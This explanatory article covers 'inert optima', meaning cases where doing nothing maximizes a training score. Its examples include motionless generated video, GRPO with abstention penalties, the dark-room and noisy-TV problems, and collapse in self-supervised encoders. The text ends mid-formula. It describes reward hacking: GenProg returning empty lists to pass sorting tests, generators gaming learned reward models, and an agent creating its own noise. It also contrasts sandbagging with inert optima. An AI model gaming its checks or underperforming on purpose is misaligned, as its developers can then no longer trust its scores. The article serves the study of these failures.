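# When doing nothing maximizes the reward, and how training avoids collapse

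## Background: training against a score, and learning without labels

A video generator rewarded for physically smooth motion can get a perfect score by showing a scene in which nothing moves. *What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem. When the team penalized only changes in acceleration, objects in the generated clips slowed down, and some vanished.

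Training a machine-learning model usually means adjusting it to raise or lower a single number, and sometimes the easiest way to get a good number is to produce an output that does nothing. This problem occurs in both reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data.

### Policies, rewards and proxy scores

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at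 random. Over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because that policy yields more reward.

For language models the vocabulary carries over with some changes. The policy is the model itself, the state is the prompt, and the whole answer usually counts as one action with one reward at the end. The answer does not determine the next prompt, so the episode is over once the model has replied. Nor does the policy start from random behaviour, since the model has already learned to write from a large body of text. Video generators fit the same mould: *PhyMotion* (2026) treats the generator as a policy that maps a text prompt to a video. If $x$ stands for the prompt, $y$ for the output and $r$ for the reward, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward:

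$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\, r(x,y)\,]$$

The thermostat's reward closely matches what its owner wants. Nobody can write such a formula for a helpful answer or a convincing video, so developers maximize a measurable proxy score instead. For mathematics and code, this may be an automatic check that the final answer is right or that the program runs, which researchers call a verifiable reward. Le and colleagues computed their proxy from the video itself. As a stand-in for velocity, they used the output of a frozen optical-flow network, which estimates how far each pixel moves between frames. A proxy score can also come from a model's confidence in its own answers, as in the methods that He, Zuo and colleagues compare in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). Where quality is largely a matter of taste, developers tend to start from human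 preferences.

### Learning a reward from preferences

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Developers train it on many comparisons, in which a judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential case, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of pairwise contests. It gives every output a hidden strength, and the probability that output $i$ beats output $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ makes this probability depend only on the difference between two scores:

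$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then adjusts the reward model's weights $\theta$ to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. For a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

When the two scores are equal, the reward model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the judge's choice scores 2 points higher than the other output, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

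The loss depends only on the difference between two outputs' scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. A reward model's score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a single score is hard to interpret without another output's score to compare it with. The loss also covers only the outputs that judges compared, but the network will return a number for any input, including kinds of output that no judge has seen.

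### From scores to a changed model

The next step is to change the policy so that its outputs score higher. Policy-gradient methods made this kind of training popular for language models. The model produces some outputs, and each receives a score. For each output, the optimizer computes a small change to the weights that would make that output more likely, then applies the change in proportion to the score. A negative score reverses the change, making the output less likely. The method needs only the score, so it works whether the score comes from a person, a software test or another network.

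However, raw rewards work poorly as multipliers. If every answer to a prompt earns between 7 and 9, the update pushes all of their probabilities up, and which ones gain most depends heavily on which answers the model happened to sample. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the expected reward for that prompt. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better than usual the output was. Lambert explains that a baseline that does not depend on the output reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

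Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, estimates the baseline with an additional network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the other members of the group supply the comparison:

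$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four outputs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared difference is 0.25, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the first and fourth outputs more likely and the other two less likely, weighting all four equally. The variance here is the sum of squared differences divided by the group size, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026). Dividing by one less than the group size, as statisticians often do, would give advantages of about ±0.87.

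Because of the division, a tiny gap in rewards can produce advantages as large as a wide gap does. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 would again give advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, so a small but consistent edge for one kind of output can steer training strongly toward it. If all four outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores for that prompt. Some versions of the method omit the division, so a small gap in rewards produces only small advantages. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sets out one such version for video.

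In the original experiment, the policy produced 64 outputs per question. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

### Training a video generator on a reward

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps, each guided by the prompt, to produce a clip. Policy-gradient training requires the probability of each output. A language model that writes one token at a time gives this probability for every answer, but for a finished diffusion clip it is generally impossible to compute in practice.

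Li and colleagues describe the usual way around this. Each denoising step counts as an action, and the log-probabilities of the steps add up to the log-probability of the whole path from noise to clip. The clip receives a single reward, which training commonly spreads over all the steps, so the reward does not show which step spoiled the result.

A generator can be trained more directly when the score is a differentiable function of the video, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in any pixel would alter the score. Le and colleagues did this with OpenSora, an openly available generator, which they first fine-tuned on 50,000 simulated clips of objects that fall, fly or slide. They then passed its new clips through frozen scoring networks, computed a penalty from the results, and sent the penalty's gradient back through those networks into the generator. This method doesn't need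 a group of samples or an advantage, because the gradient gives the change in each weight that lowers the penalty. Training follows that gradient even when it leads to a clip without motion.

### Reward hacking and the penalty for drift

Reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor results by the standard the designers care about. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimize for it.

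Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic therefore earns a reward of 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no pair of policies is reversed in this way, so an incomplete proxy can be harmless.

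Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no proxy passes this test when policies may choose among actions at random, in any proportions. The exceptions are proxies that order all policies exactly as the true reward does, and cases where either the proxy or the true reward ranks all policies as equal. But a proxy fails the test if any reversal exists, even if training would never reach it. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

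*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what a developer can check. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the policy training started from. An experiment in *CoRe* (2026) meets this definition if motion and image quality can stand in for the true reward. The researchers trained a video reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, froze it, and optimized a generator against it for 1,000 steps. The reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and a measure of image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. By step 500, the reward model scored generated clips higher than real ones (0.753 against 0.554). The comparisons it was trained on had not prepared it to score the clips the generator was now producing.

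Developers usually limit this by penalizing drift. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and penalize the policy by an amount that grows as its output probabilities move away from the copy's. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Weakening the penalty lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase its reward.

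An anchor is any training term that keeps the policy close to a reference model or to real data. The 1,000-step run in *CoRe* used the ordinary supervised video loss as an anchor, but its clips still lost most of their motion. Without the anchor, the clips degraded much faster, beginning to blur around step 15 and collapsing by step 100.

### Learning without labels

Self-supervised learning needs no reward or judge. It usually produces an encoder, a network that turns an input such as an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers that other programs can use to classify or search. Joint embedding is a widespread way to train an encoder, and *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) describes a simple form of it.

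They take an image and make two altered copies, or views, by cropping it at random and distorting its colours. The encoder processes both views. A further network, which they discard after training, maps the results to the two vectors that the loss compares. The agreement part of the loss is the squared distance between these vectors, averaged over the $n$ images in a batch:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z_i - z'_i \rVert^2$$

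Here $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the vectors for the two views of image $i$. To lower this number, the network has to give similar vectors to two crops of the same dog, even if their colours differ. Researchers hope the encoder will keep what the views share, which is largely the content of the picture, and drop what differs between them. Training doesn't need a label saying that the picture shows a dog, because it relies instead on the fact that both views come from one image.

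Encoders of this kind can perform nearly as well as those trained with labels. Bardes and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, then froze it and fitted only a linear classifier to its outputs. The classifier was right on 73.2% of test images, compared with 76.5% for a network of the same design trained with labels throughout. The researchers needed more than the agreement loss to achieve this. The network produces both of the vectors being compared, so it can bring that loss to zero by mapping every image to the same vector.

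## What an inert optimum is, and what it is not

An encoder that maps every image to the same vector gets a perfect score with useless output, as does a video generator that shows a frozen scene.

An output is inert if it is nearly the same whatever the input, like a constant vector or a stock refusal. It is also inert if it changes nothing, like a video whose frames are all identical or an idle agent that leaves the world as it would have been anyway. A video generator can be inert in this second sense and still follow its prompts, for example by producing a motionless video of a horse for one prompt and of a lake for another.

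For an exact definition, write $J(\pi)$ for the average proxy score of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ for a policy that always produces an inert output. The score $J(\pi_0)$ is the do-nothing baseline. Given a set of policies $\Pi$, there is an inert optimum over $\Pi$ if

$$J(\pi_0) \ge J(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

The meaning of the inequality depends on which policies belong to $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ contains every conceivable policy, the inequality means that no amount of skill can beat doing nothing. If it contains only the policies that the model could carry out with its present skill, doing nothing may be the best choice now but a poor one after more training. Training can also drift to the inert policy and get stuck there even though a better policy is within reach. The inequality excludes this case, so it is not an inert optimum, although the finished model looks the same.

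The inequality allows ties, which are common. Le and colleagues, for example, penalize changes in acceleration. A falling ball has constant acceleration, so a perfect clip of it would tie with a frozen scene. But few generators render a fall perfectly, and every error adds to the penalty, which a frozen scene avoids because it has no motion.

### When silence is the best answer

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away 4 for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I don't know". A model that answers correctly with probability $p$ can expect

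$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-4) = 5p - 4$$

points per question. This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. At 70% accuracy the model loses 0.5 points per question on average and does better by staying silent. At 90% it gains 0.5 and should answer. Silence is an inert optimum for the weaker model but not for the stronger one, under the same rule and on the same questions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a test should deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each error to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. At $t = 0.8$, the penalty is 4 points. The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses when it tests open language models under such rules. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version, in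 which a correct answer earns $1-t$, an error loses $t$ and the expected score is $p - t$.

An average accuracy of 70% can hide large differences between questions. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. If it can tell the two halves apart, it should answer only the easier questions, which earns 0.75 points per answer, or 0.375 per question overall. Answering nothing is best only when the model cannot identify any group of questions that it gets right more than 80% of the time. The scoring rule rewards answering selectively but, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, it does not ensure that the model knows its own chances of being right.

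The penalty for wrong answers is meant to discourage guessing. Many benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages models to bluff. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, therefore scores a wrong guess below an abstention. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, a model with 70% accuracy should abstain, and the inert optimum is not a scoring error. It becomes a problem if the penalty exaggerates the harm, or if abstaining prevents the model from improving.

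### Training that gets stuck

In a standard practice task for reinforcement learning, a car has to climb out of a valley. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a target on the right-hand hill and loses points for the force it uses. A car that never moves scores 0, and one that reaches the target without wasting force scores far more, so standing still is not the best policy. But an agent that starts with random pushes loses points for each one and may not reach the target for a long time. The task's documentation, *MountainCarContinuous v0*, warns that such an agent will learn not to move and "won't find the target anymore". Skalse and colleagues note that convergence to suboptimal policies is a well-known issue in reinforcement learning.

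GRPO can get stuck in a similar way when all outputs in a group earn the same reward $c$, because the group then provides no learning signal. Each reward equals the group mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula for the advantage becomes 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that implementations set every advantage to zero in this case by convention. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the loss then has no gradient, whatever the policy's weights. If training includes a KL penalty, only that penalty still acts.

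The value of $c$ makes no difference. The policy learns nothing from a group of 64 correct answers or from a group of 64 refusals. The correct answers need no improvement, but the refusals may have replaced something better, and training can't reveal this until the policy happens to try something else. If the policy attempts an answer once in 1,000 outputs, about 6% of groups of 64 will contain an attempt, compared with 0.8% of groups of 8.

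The signal weakens well before it disappears. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the size of a GRPO update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of the $G$ outputs succeed. With 64 outputs, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half succeed and 0.12 when only one does.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the extra weight of the 4-point deduction for an error when attempts are rare. If three of the four outputs in a group are silent and the fourth is a correct answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The answer's advantage is +1.73, and each silence gets −0.58. If the answer is wrong, the rewards are −4, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are −1.73 and +0.58. The update for an error is exactly as large as the update for a success. As long as attempts are this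 rare, training pushes the policy toward answering whenever more than half of its attempts are right, instead of more than 80%. It would push a mostly silent model with 70% accuracy toward answering, even though that model would score best by staying silent. Versions of GRPO without the division keep the penalty at full size. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, describe a related effect for rewards based on agreement among answers. When nearly all the answers in a group are the same, the division preserves only the sign of the gap between the two rewards.

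An inert optimum that depends on the model's current skill can trap the model. If it stops answering at 70% accuracy, every reward in each group is 0, so it gets no signal that could raise its accuracy to 90%, where answering would earn more reward than staying silent.

### Where inert optima come from

Some scores count only things done wrong and ignore things left undone. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes one example. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave a buggy sorting program to GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code until it passes a set of tests. The tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which the tests did not count as out of order. A correct sorting program would have scored equally well, but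 it was harder to find. Similarly, a language model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but Kalai and colleagues observe that it fails at the basic task of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of real text.

Consistency scores, such as the agreement loss for encoders and the smoothness penalty for video, also create inert optima. They compare the model's outputs with each other, so any constant output satisfies them, regardless of what the outputs should contain.

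The third source is an average taken only over what the model attempted. Selective prediction, in which a classifier may decline to classify some inputs, shows how this works. In the notation of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a selection function $g(x)$ equals 1 when the classifier accepts an input and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs. On a test set of $N$ examples with losses $\ell_i$, these are

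$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}$$

Suppose that a classifier reads 1,000 medical scans and gets 900 right. If it accepts them all, its risk is 10%. If it accepts only the ten it is most confident about and gets those right, its risk is 0% and its coverage is 1%. At zero coverage it makes no predictions and therefore no errors, and the formula for risk becomes 0/0. A developer who chose a classifier by its error count, or by its selective risk alone, would favour one that makes almost no predictions.

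Selective risk is still useful. As *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) explains, it measures how likely the result is to be wrong for a patient whose scan the system has accepted. Problems arise when it is the only target. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to include coverage. A developer can set a maximum risk and maximize coverage within that limit, in which case a classifier that always abstains meets the limit but ranks last because its coverage is zero. Or the developer can set a minimum coverage and minimize risk, which rules out constant abstention.

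### The dark room

An argument about inert optima has also run for years in the theory of the brain. The free-energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that organisms perceive, learn and act so as to minimize surprise. Surprise here is a measure of improbability. If an organism's model of the world $m$ gives a sensation $s$ the probability $p(s \mid m)$, the surprise is $-\log p(s \mid m)$. Free energy is an upper bound on this quantity. Critics raise the dark-room problem, which runs as follows:

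1. An agent has no aim except to minimize its surprise over time.
2. The more predictable its sensations are, the less surprise it experiences.
3. Sensations are as predictable as possible in a dark, silent room where nothing happens.
4. The agent can reach such a room and stay there.
5. Therefore the agent should go to the room and never leave.

Animals play and explore, so either the theory or one of the premises is false. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, denies that predictable sensations always mean low surprise. The sensations in a dark room have low entropy by themselves, but their surprise depends on how improbable they are under the agent's own model. Suppose the model gives darkness a probability of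 1% and divides the other 99% equally among ten everyday scenes. Each moment of darkness then has a surprise of 4.6 (using natural logarithms) and each everyday scene only 2.3, so leaving the room lowers the agent's surprise. Friston and colleagues add that some animals do live in caves, and that evolution has given them models suited to the dark.

Thornton, the information theorist, sees a dilemma in this. If a theorist may credit agents with any expectations, the principle fits every behaviour and is true by definition. If an agent's expectations come only from how often it has met each sensation, the dark room is the best place for it to be. Friston accepts that the principle is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive.

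*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) argues that hunger would not drive the agent out, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. It is also unclear why an agent that expects light should get up and find some when it could start to expect darkness instead. In the example above, a model that learned from the room would raise the probability of darkness toward 1, and the surprise would fall toward zero. Friston's answer therefore requires some expectations that do not change with experience. A designer who scores a model against a target must likewise choose whether the model can change that target. Doing nothing scores badly against a fixed target that requires activity, but a model that can change the target can make it match an inert output.

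Two replies appeared in the same journal. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that organisms hold optimistic predictions, such as expecting adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and act to make them true. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer that if the dark room had a drip and a thermostat, every bodily prediction would come true, yet people would still want to leave. They add that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants, so the reply brings back the desires that the theory was meant to replace. People also make pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to prevent it, rather than drink more to make the prediction true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* is more sympathetic to Friston's theory but also rejects this use of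 "optimism", since an agent that expected to sit in the dark would be optimistic in the same sense.

The other reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences*, is that an agent minimizing its long-term surprise has to learn about the world first, and will accept some surprise now in order to predict better later. The quantity it minimizes, expected free energy, contains a term that rewards gaining information. But in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Seth's three co-authors, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, derived what they consider the natural extension of free energy into the future and found that it discourages exploration. On their account, expected free energy is a different quantity, and exploration does not follow directly from minimizing free energy over a longer period.

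Experiments with artificial agents have reproduced the dark room. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for reaching states that were probable given what it had seen so far. In a maze where nothing else moved, the agent learned to stand in place. In a second environment, where butterflies flew about at random, the same reward taught it to catch them, because each capture made the scene more predictable. Whether there is an inert optimum therefore depends on both the reward and whether the surroundings stay calm when the agent does nothing.

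Adding a term for information gain does not guarantee that an agent will avoid an inert optimum either. In *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), Champion, Grześ and colleagues built an agent to minimize expected free energy and found that it kept choosing one action, "down". It became very good at predicting the result of that action and gathered too little data about the others. Moving down earned a reward of zero on average and the other actions earned less, so switching would not have increased its reward. A version of the agent that only maximized reward solved the task. The researchers conclude that the right formula for the information term is still an open question, so the formula they used may be at fault rather than the whole theory.

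### The noisy television

If rewarding predictability leads an agent to stay in a dark room, a designer might reward surprise instead. Curiosity-driven agents earn a reward when their predictions are wrong, which encourages them to visit unfamiliar places. This works well in mazes and many video games. In experiments by Hugessen and colleagues, an agent rewarded for surprise found its way through a maze but avoided catching butterflies.

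This approach is vulnerable to randomness that learning cannot remove. An agent can keep collecting reward by watching television static, which never becomes predictable. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that when events are random, even an agent with a perfect model of the world earns an expected reward equal to their entropy, so it seeks out the most random events available. The researchers put such a television in a maze and found that it drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

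One early remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, since random noise should never become easier to predict. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested a version of this in an environment with some random regions. After 35,000 steps, the agent's average prediction error was 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. The error measured in a random region rises and falls by chance, and the agent was rewarded for the falls.

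An agent that stands in front of a screen looks as idle as one in a dark room, but the two agents maximize opposite scores, and an agent watching a screen need not be idle. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an experiment in which the agent had a remote control for the television. A method designed to ignore anything the agent could not affect failed because the remote let the agent cause the noise itself. An agent that keeps changing the channel is active, so this is reward hacking without an inert output.

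### Failures that look similar

Mode collapse is a loss of variety, which Kalai and colleagues describe as a failure to produce the full range of valid responses. A model might answer every request for fiction with a competent detective story and still answer questions about chemistry. Its outputs have content, and a blank page might score much lower.

In entropy collapse, the policy puts more and more of its probability on one output for a given prompt, until repeated samples are all alike. Little is lost if that output is the right answer. Hwang and Hwang analyse how rewards for agreement cause this collapse, usually onto whichever answer was most common at the start. A policy can lose nearly all its entropy without becoming inert, because its answers to different questions can still differ. It becomes inert if it settles on the same answer to every question.

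Models can also deteriorate when developers train them on text or images that earlier models generated. Rare kinds of example tend to disappear first, and after several generations the outputs may become uniform. This can happen even when no proxy score favours uniform outputs, because the model is faithfully imitating data that have become less varied.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, also differs from an inert optimum. A model that sandbags can do a task but holds back, for example in a test of dangerous abilities. A refusal may look the same in either case, but the do-nothing baseline can help to tell them apart. If refusing earns 0 and the model could have earned 0.5 by answering, the refusal did not maximize its score. The model may still have become stuck refusing during training, so a low score alone does not show that it underperformed deliberately.

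### Hard cases

Doing nothing is sometimes right. When someone asks for instructions to make a nerve agent, the best answer is a refusal, and a stock refusal is enough. A model that refuses this request but helps with others is not following an inert policy, because its response depends on the request. If a training set contained only requests like this one, refusing everything would earn the highest score. That policy would be an inert optimum, and on those prompts it would also be what the developers want. Whether an inert optimum exists depends on the score and the set of inputs. An inert optimum amounts to reward hacking only if the resulting policy is worse by the developers' standard, which in this case would show only when the model received a harmless request.

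A motionless clip is a good response to a prompt for a still lake at dawn and a bad response to a prompt for a galloping horse. If the score ranks the motionless clip first for both prompts, a developer can detect the fault only by including the horse prompt or another prompt that requires movement.

The hardest case is a customer-service agent that is right not to refund a ticket, as in some tasks in the benchmark τ-bench. A competent agent looks up the booking, reads the refund rules, finds that the customer does not qualify and explains why. An idle agent does none of this, and the ticket still isn't refunded. If the score depends only on the final state of the database, the two agents tie, and even a small penalty for each step would put the idle one ahead. But the competent agent's decision depends on the booking, and it would have refunded a customer who qualified. To distinguish the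 two agents, a test needs to include such a customer or score the explanation as well as the database.

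## How self-supervised learning collapses and how it is prevented

An encoder that maps every image to the same vector has an agreement loss of zero, the lowest possible value because the loss is a sum of squares. An encoder that gives different images different vectors can at best match this loss, by giving both views of each image exactly the same vector. In question answering, by contrast, a model that answers enough questions correctly can score higher than one that never answers.

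Many newer methods are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), in which a second network predicts the vector for one part or view of an input from the vector for another. These methods can still collapse. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, prove that a constant encoder, paired with a predictor that always outputs the same constant, brings both the agreement loss and the prediction loss to zero, whatever their positive weights.

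### How training reaches the constant solution

A tie does not explain why training should end at the constant rather than at a useful encoder. An encoder with a single weight shows what happens. Let the input be a number $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, let the encoder output $z = wx$, and suppose that the difference between two views, $x - x'$, has variance 0.5. The agreement loss is

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(wx - wx')^2\big] = w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x-x')^2\big] = 0.5\,w^2$$

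Its gradient is $w$. If training follows the gradient downhill in continuous time, then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -w, \qquad w(t) = w(0)\,e^{-t}$$

The weight falls to 37% of its starting value after one unit of time and to 0.7% after five, and it keeps falling. The views differ by noise that this encoder cannot remove, so it can only bring them closer by shrinking all its outputs.

If there is only one weight, multiplying the output by a large number undoes its shrinkage. This doesn't work with several inputs, because their weights shrink at different speeds. Suppose the output is $\sum_k w_k x_k$, and the difference between views has variance $v_k$ in feature $k$ and is uncorrelated across features. Then each weight decays as $e^{-2v_k t}$, so the features that vary most between views disappear first. A feature that is identical in both views has $v_k = 0$ and keeps its full weight, even if it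 is useless.

Deep networks fall in the same way. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained a network they call SimSiam, which encodes both views with the same weights and passes one of the results through a small predictor $h$. Its loss is the negative cosine similarity between the prediction $p_1 = h(z_1)$ and the other view's vector $z_2$:

$$D(p_1, z_2) = -\frac{p_1}{\lVert p_1 \rVert}\cdot\frac{z_2}{\lVert z_2 \rVert}$$

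The lowest possible loss is −1. When the gradient could change both sides of this comparison, the loss quickly reached −1, and a linear classifier fitted to the encoder's outputs correctly classified 0.1% of ImageNet photographs, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Chen and He note that chance-level accuracy does not prove collapse, since a run whose loss diverges could score as badly. They therefore also measured how much the outputs varied from image to image, and found a standard deviation of zero.

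A network can learn well at first and still collapse later. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, trained small networks to match image vectors with class-label vectors, letting both change. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell, while the loss kept improving. In their mathematical model, the vectors don't collapse if every sample fits its class, but a small fraction of samples that can't be classified consistently is enough to pull the label vectors together. The smaller the fraction, the longer this takes.

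### Partial collapse

In dimensional collapse, an encoder avoids giving every image the same output but still wastes most of its output dimensions. For example, it can produce 64 numbers per image that are all multiples of one quantity, such as overall brightness. Different images then get different vectors, but the vectors all lie along a single line.

Researchers often measure it by effective rank. If $p_i$ is the share of the outputs' total variance that lies along direction $i$, then

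$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is 4 when four directions hold equal shares of the variance, and 1.18 when one direction holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each.

*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) found dimensional collapse in methods that prevent complete collapse. It attributes this to altering the images strongly along some features and to training's own tendency to favour solutions that use few directions. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) adds that several groups found the degree of dimensional collapse to be a good proxy for how well an encoder serves later tasks.

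A low effective rank is a reason to suspect collapse, but a high one is weaker evidence of a useful representation, because variance can be spread evenly over many directions without those directions carrying anything useful. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained small encoders on STL-10, a set of photographs for a ten-way classification test. One encoder had an effective rank of 248 out of a possible 256, and a classifier built on it reached 51.1% accuracy. Another, which differed only in the term used to prevent collapse, had an effective rank of 88, and a classifier built on it reached 55.0%.

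### Remedies that make the constant costly

One group of remedies changes the objective so that a constant encoder scores badly. The oldest of these is to add negative examples, which are vectors from other images. A contrastive loss rewards the encoder for making the two views of an image more similar to each other than to the negatives. With cosine similarity $\text{sim}$, a temperature $\tau$ and $K$ negatives $z_k$, the usual form is

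$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z,z')/\tau}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(z,z')/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\,\text{sim}(z,z_k)/\tau}}$$

A constant encoder makes every similarity equal to 1, so the fraction is $1/(K+1)$ and the loss is $\log(K+1)$, or about 5.5 with 255 negatives. An encoder that gives matching views a similarity of 1 and all other pairs a similarity of 0 gets a loss of about 0.0002 at a temperature of 0.07.

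SimCLR takes its negatives from the other images in the batch, and works well only with large batches, such as 4,096 images. MoCo instead takes them from a queue of vectors saved from earlier batches. Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that the repulsion between images also stalls once all the vectors are nearly alike, which is when it is most needed, because no direction then separates them better than any other. When they cut the batch from 512 images to 128, the accuracy of a contrastive encoder fell from 51.6% to 44.2%. When they added a regularizer that directly scores the spread of the outputs, the same cut lowered accuracy only from 55.0% to 52.8%.

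VICReg, the method that Bardes and colleagues introduced, needs no negatives. It adds two terms to the agreement loss. The first sets a floor under the standard deviation of each of the $d$ output dimensions across a batch $Z$:

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\text{Var}(z^j) + \epsilon}\Big)$$

Here $z^j$ contains the values of dimension $j$ for the whole batch, and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. A constant encoder has no variance, so the penalty for each dimension is $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$. VICReg applies the term to both views with a weight of 25, so the constant encoder's loss is 49.5.

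Putting a price on the constant does not guarantee that something else is cheaper. In the one-weight example the output's standard deviation is $|w|$, so a floor with weight $\mu$ changes the loss, leaving out $\epsilon$, to

$$L(w) = 0.5\,w^2 + \mu\max(0,\, 1 - |w|)$$

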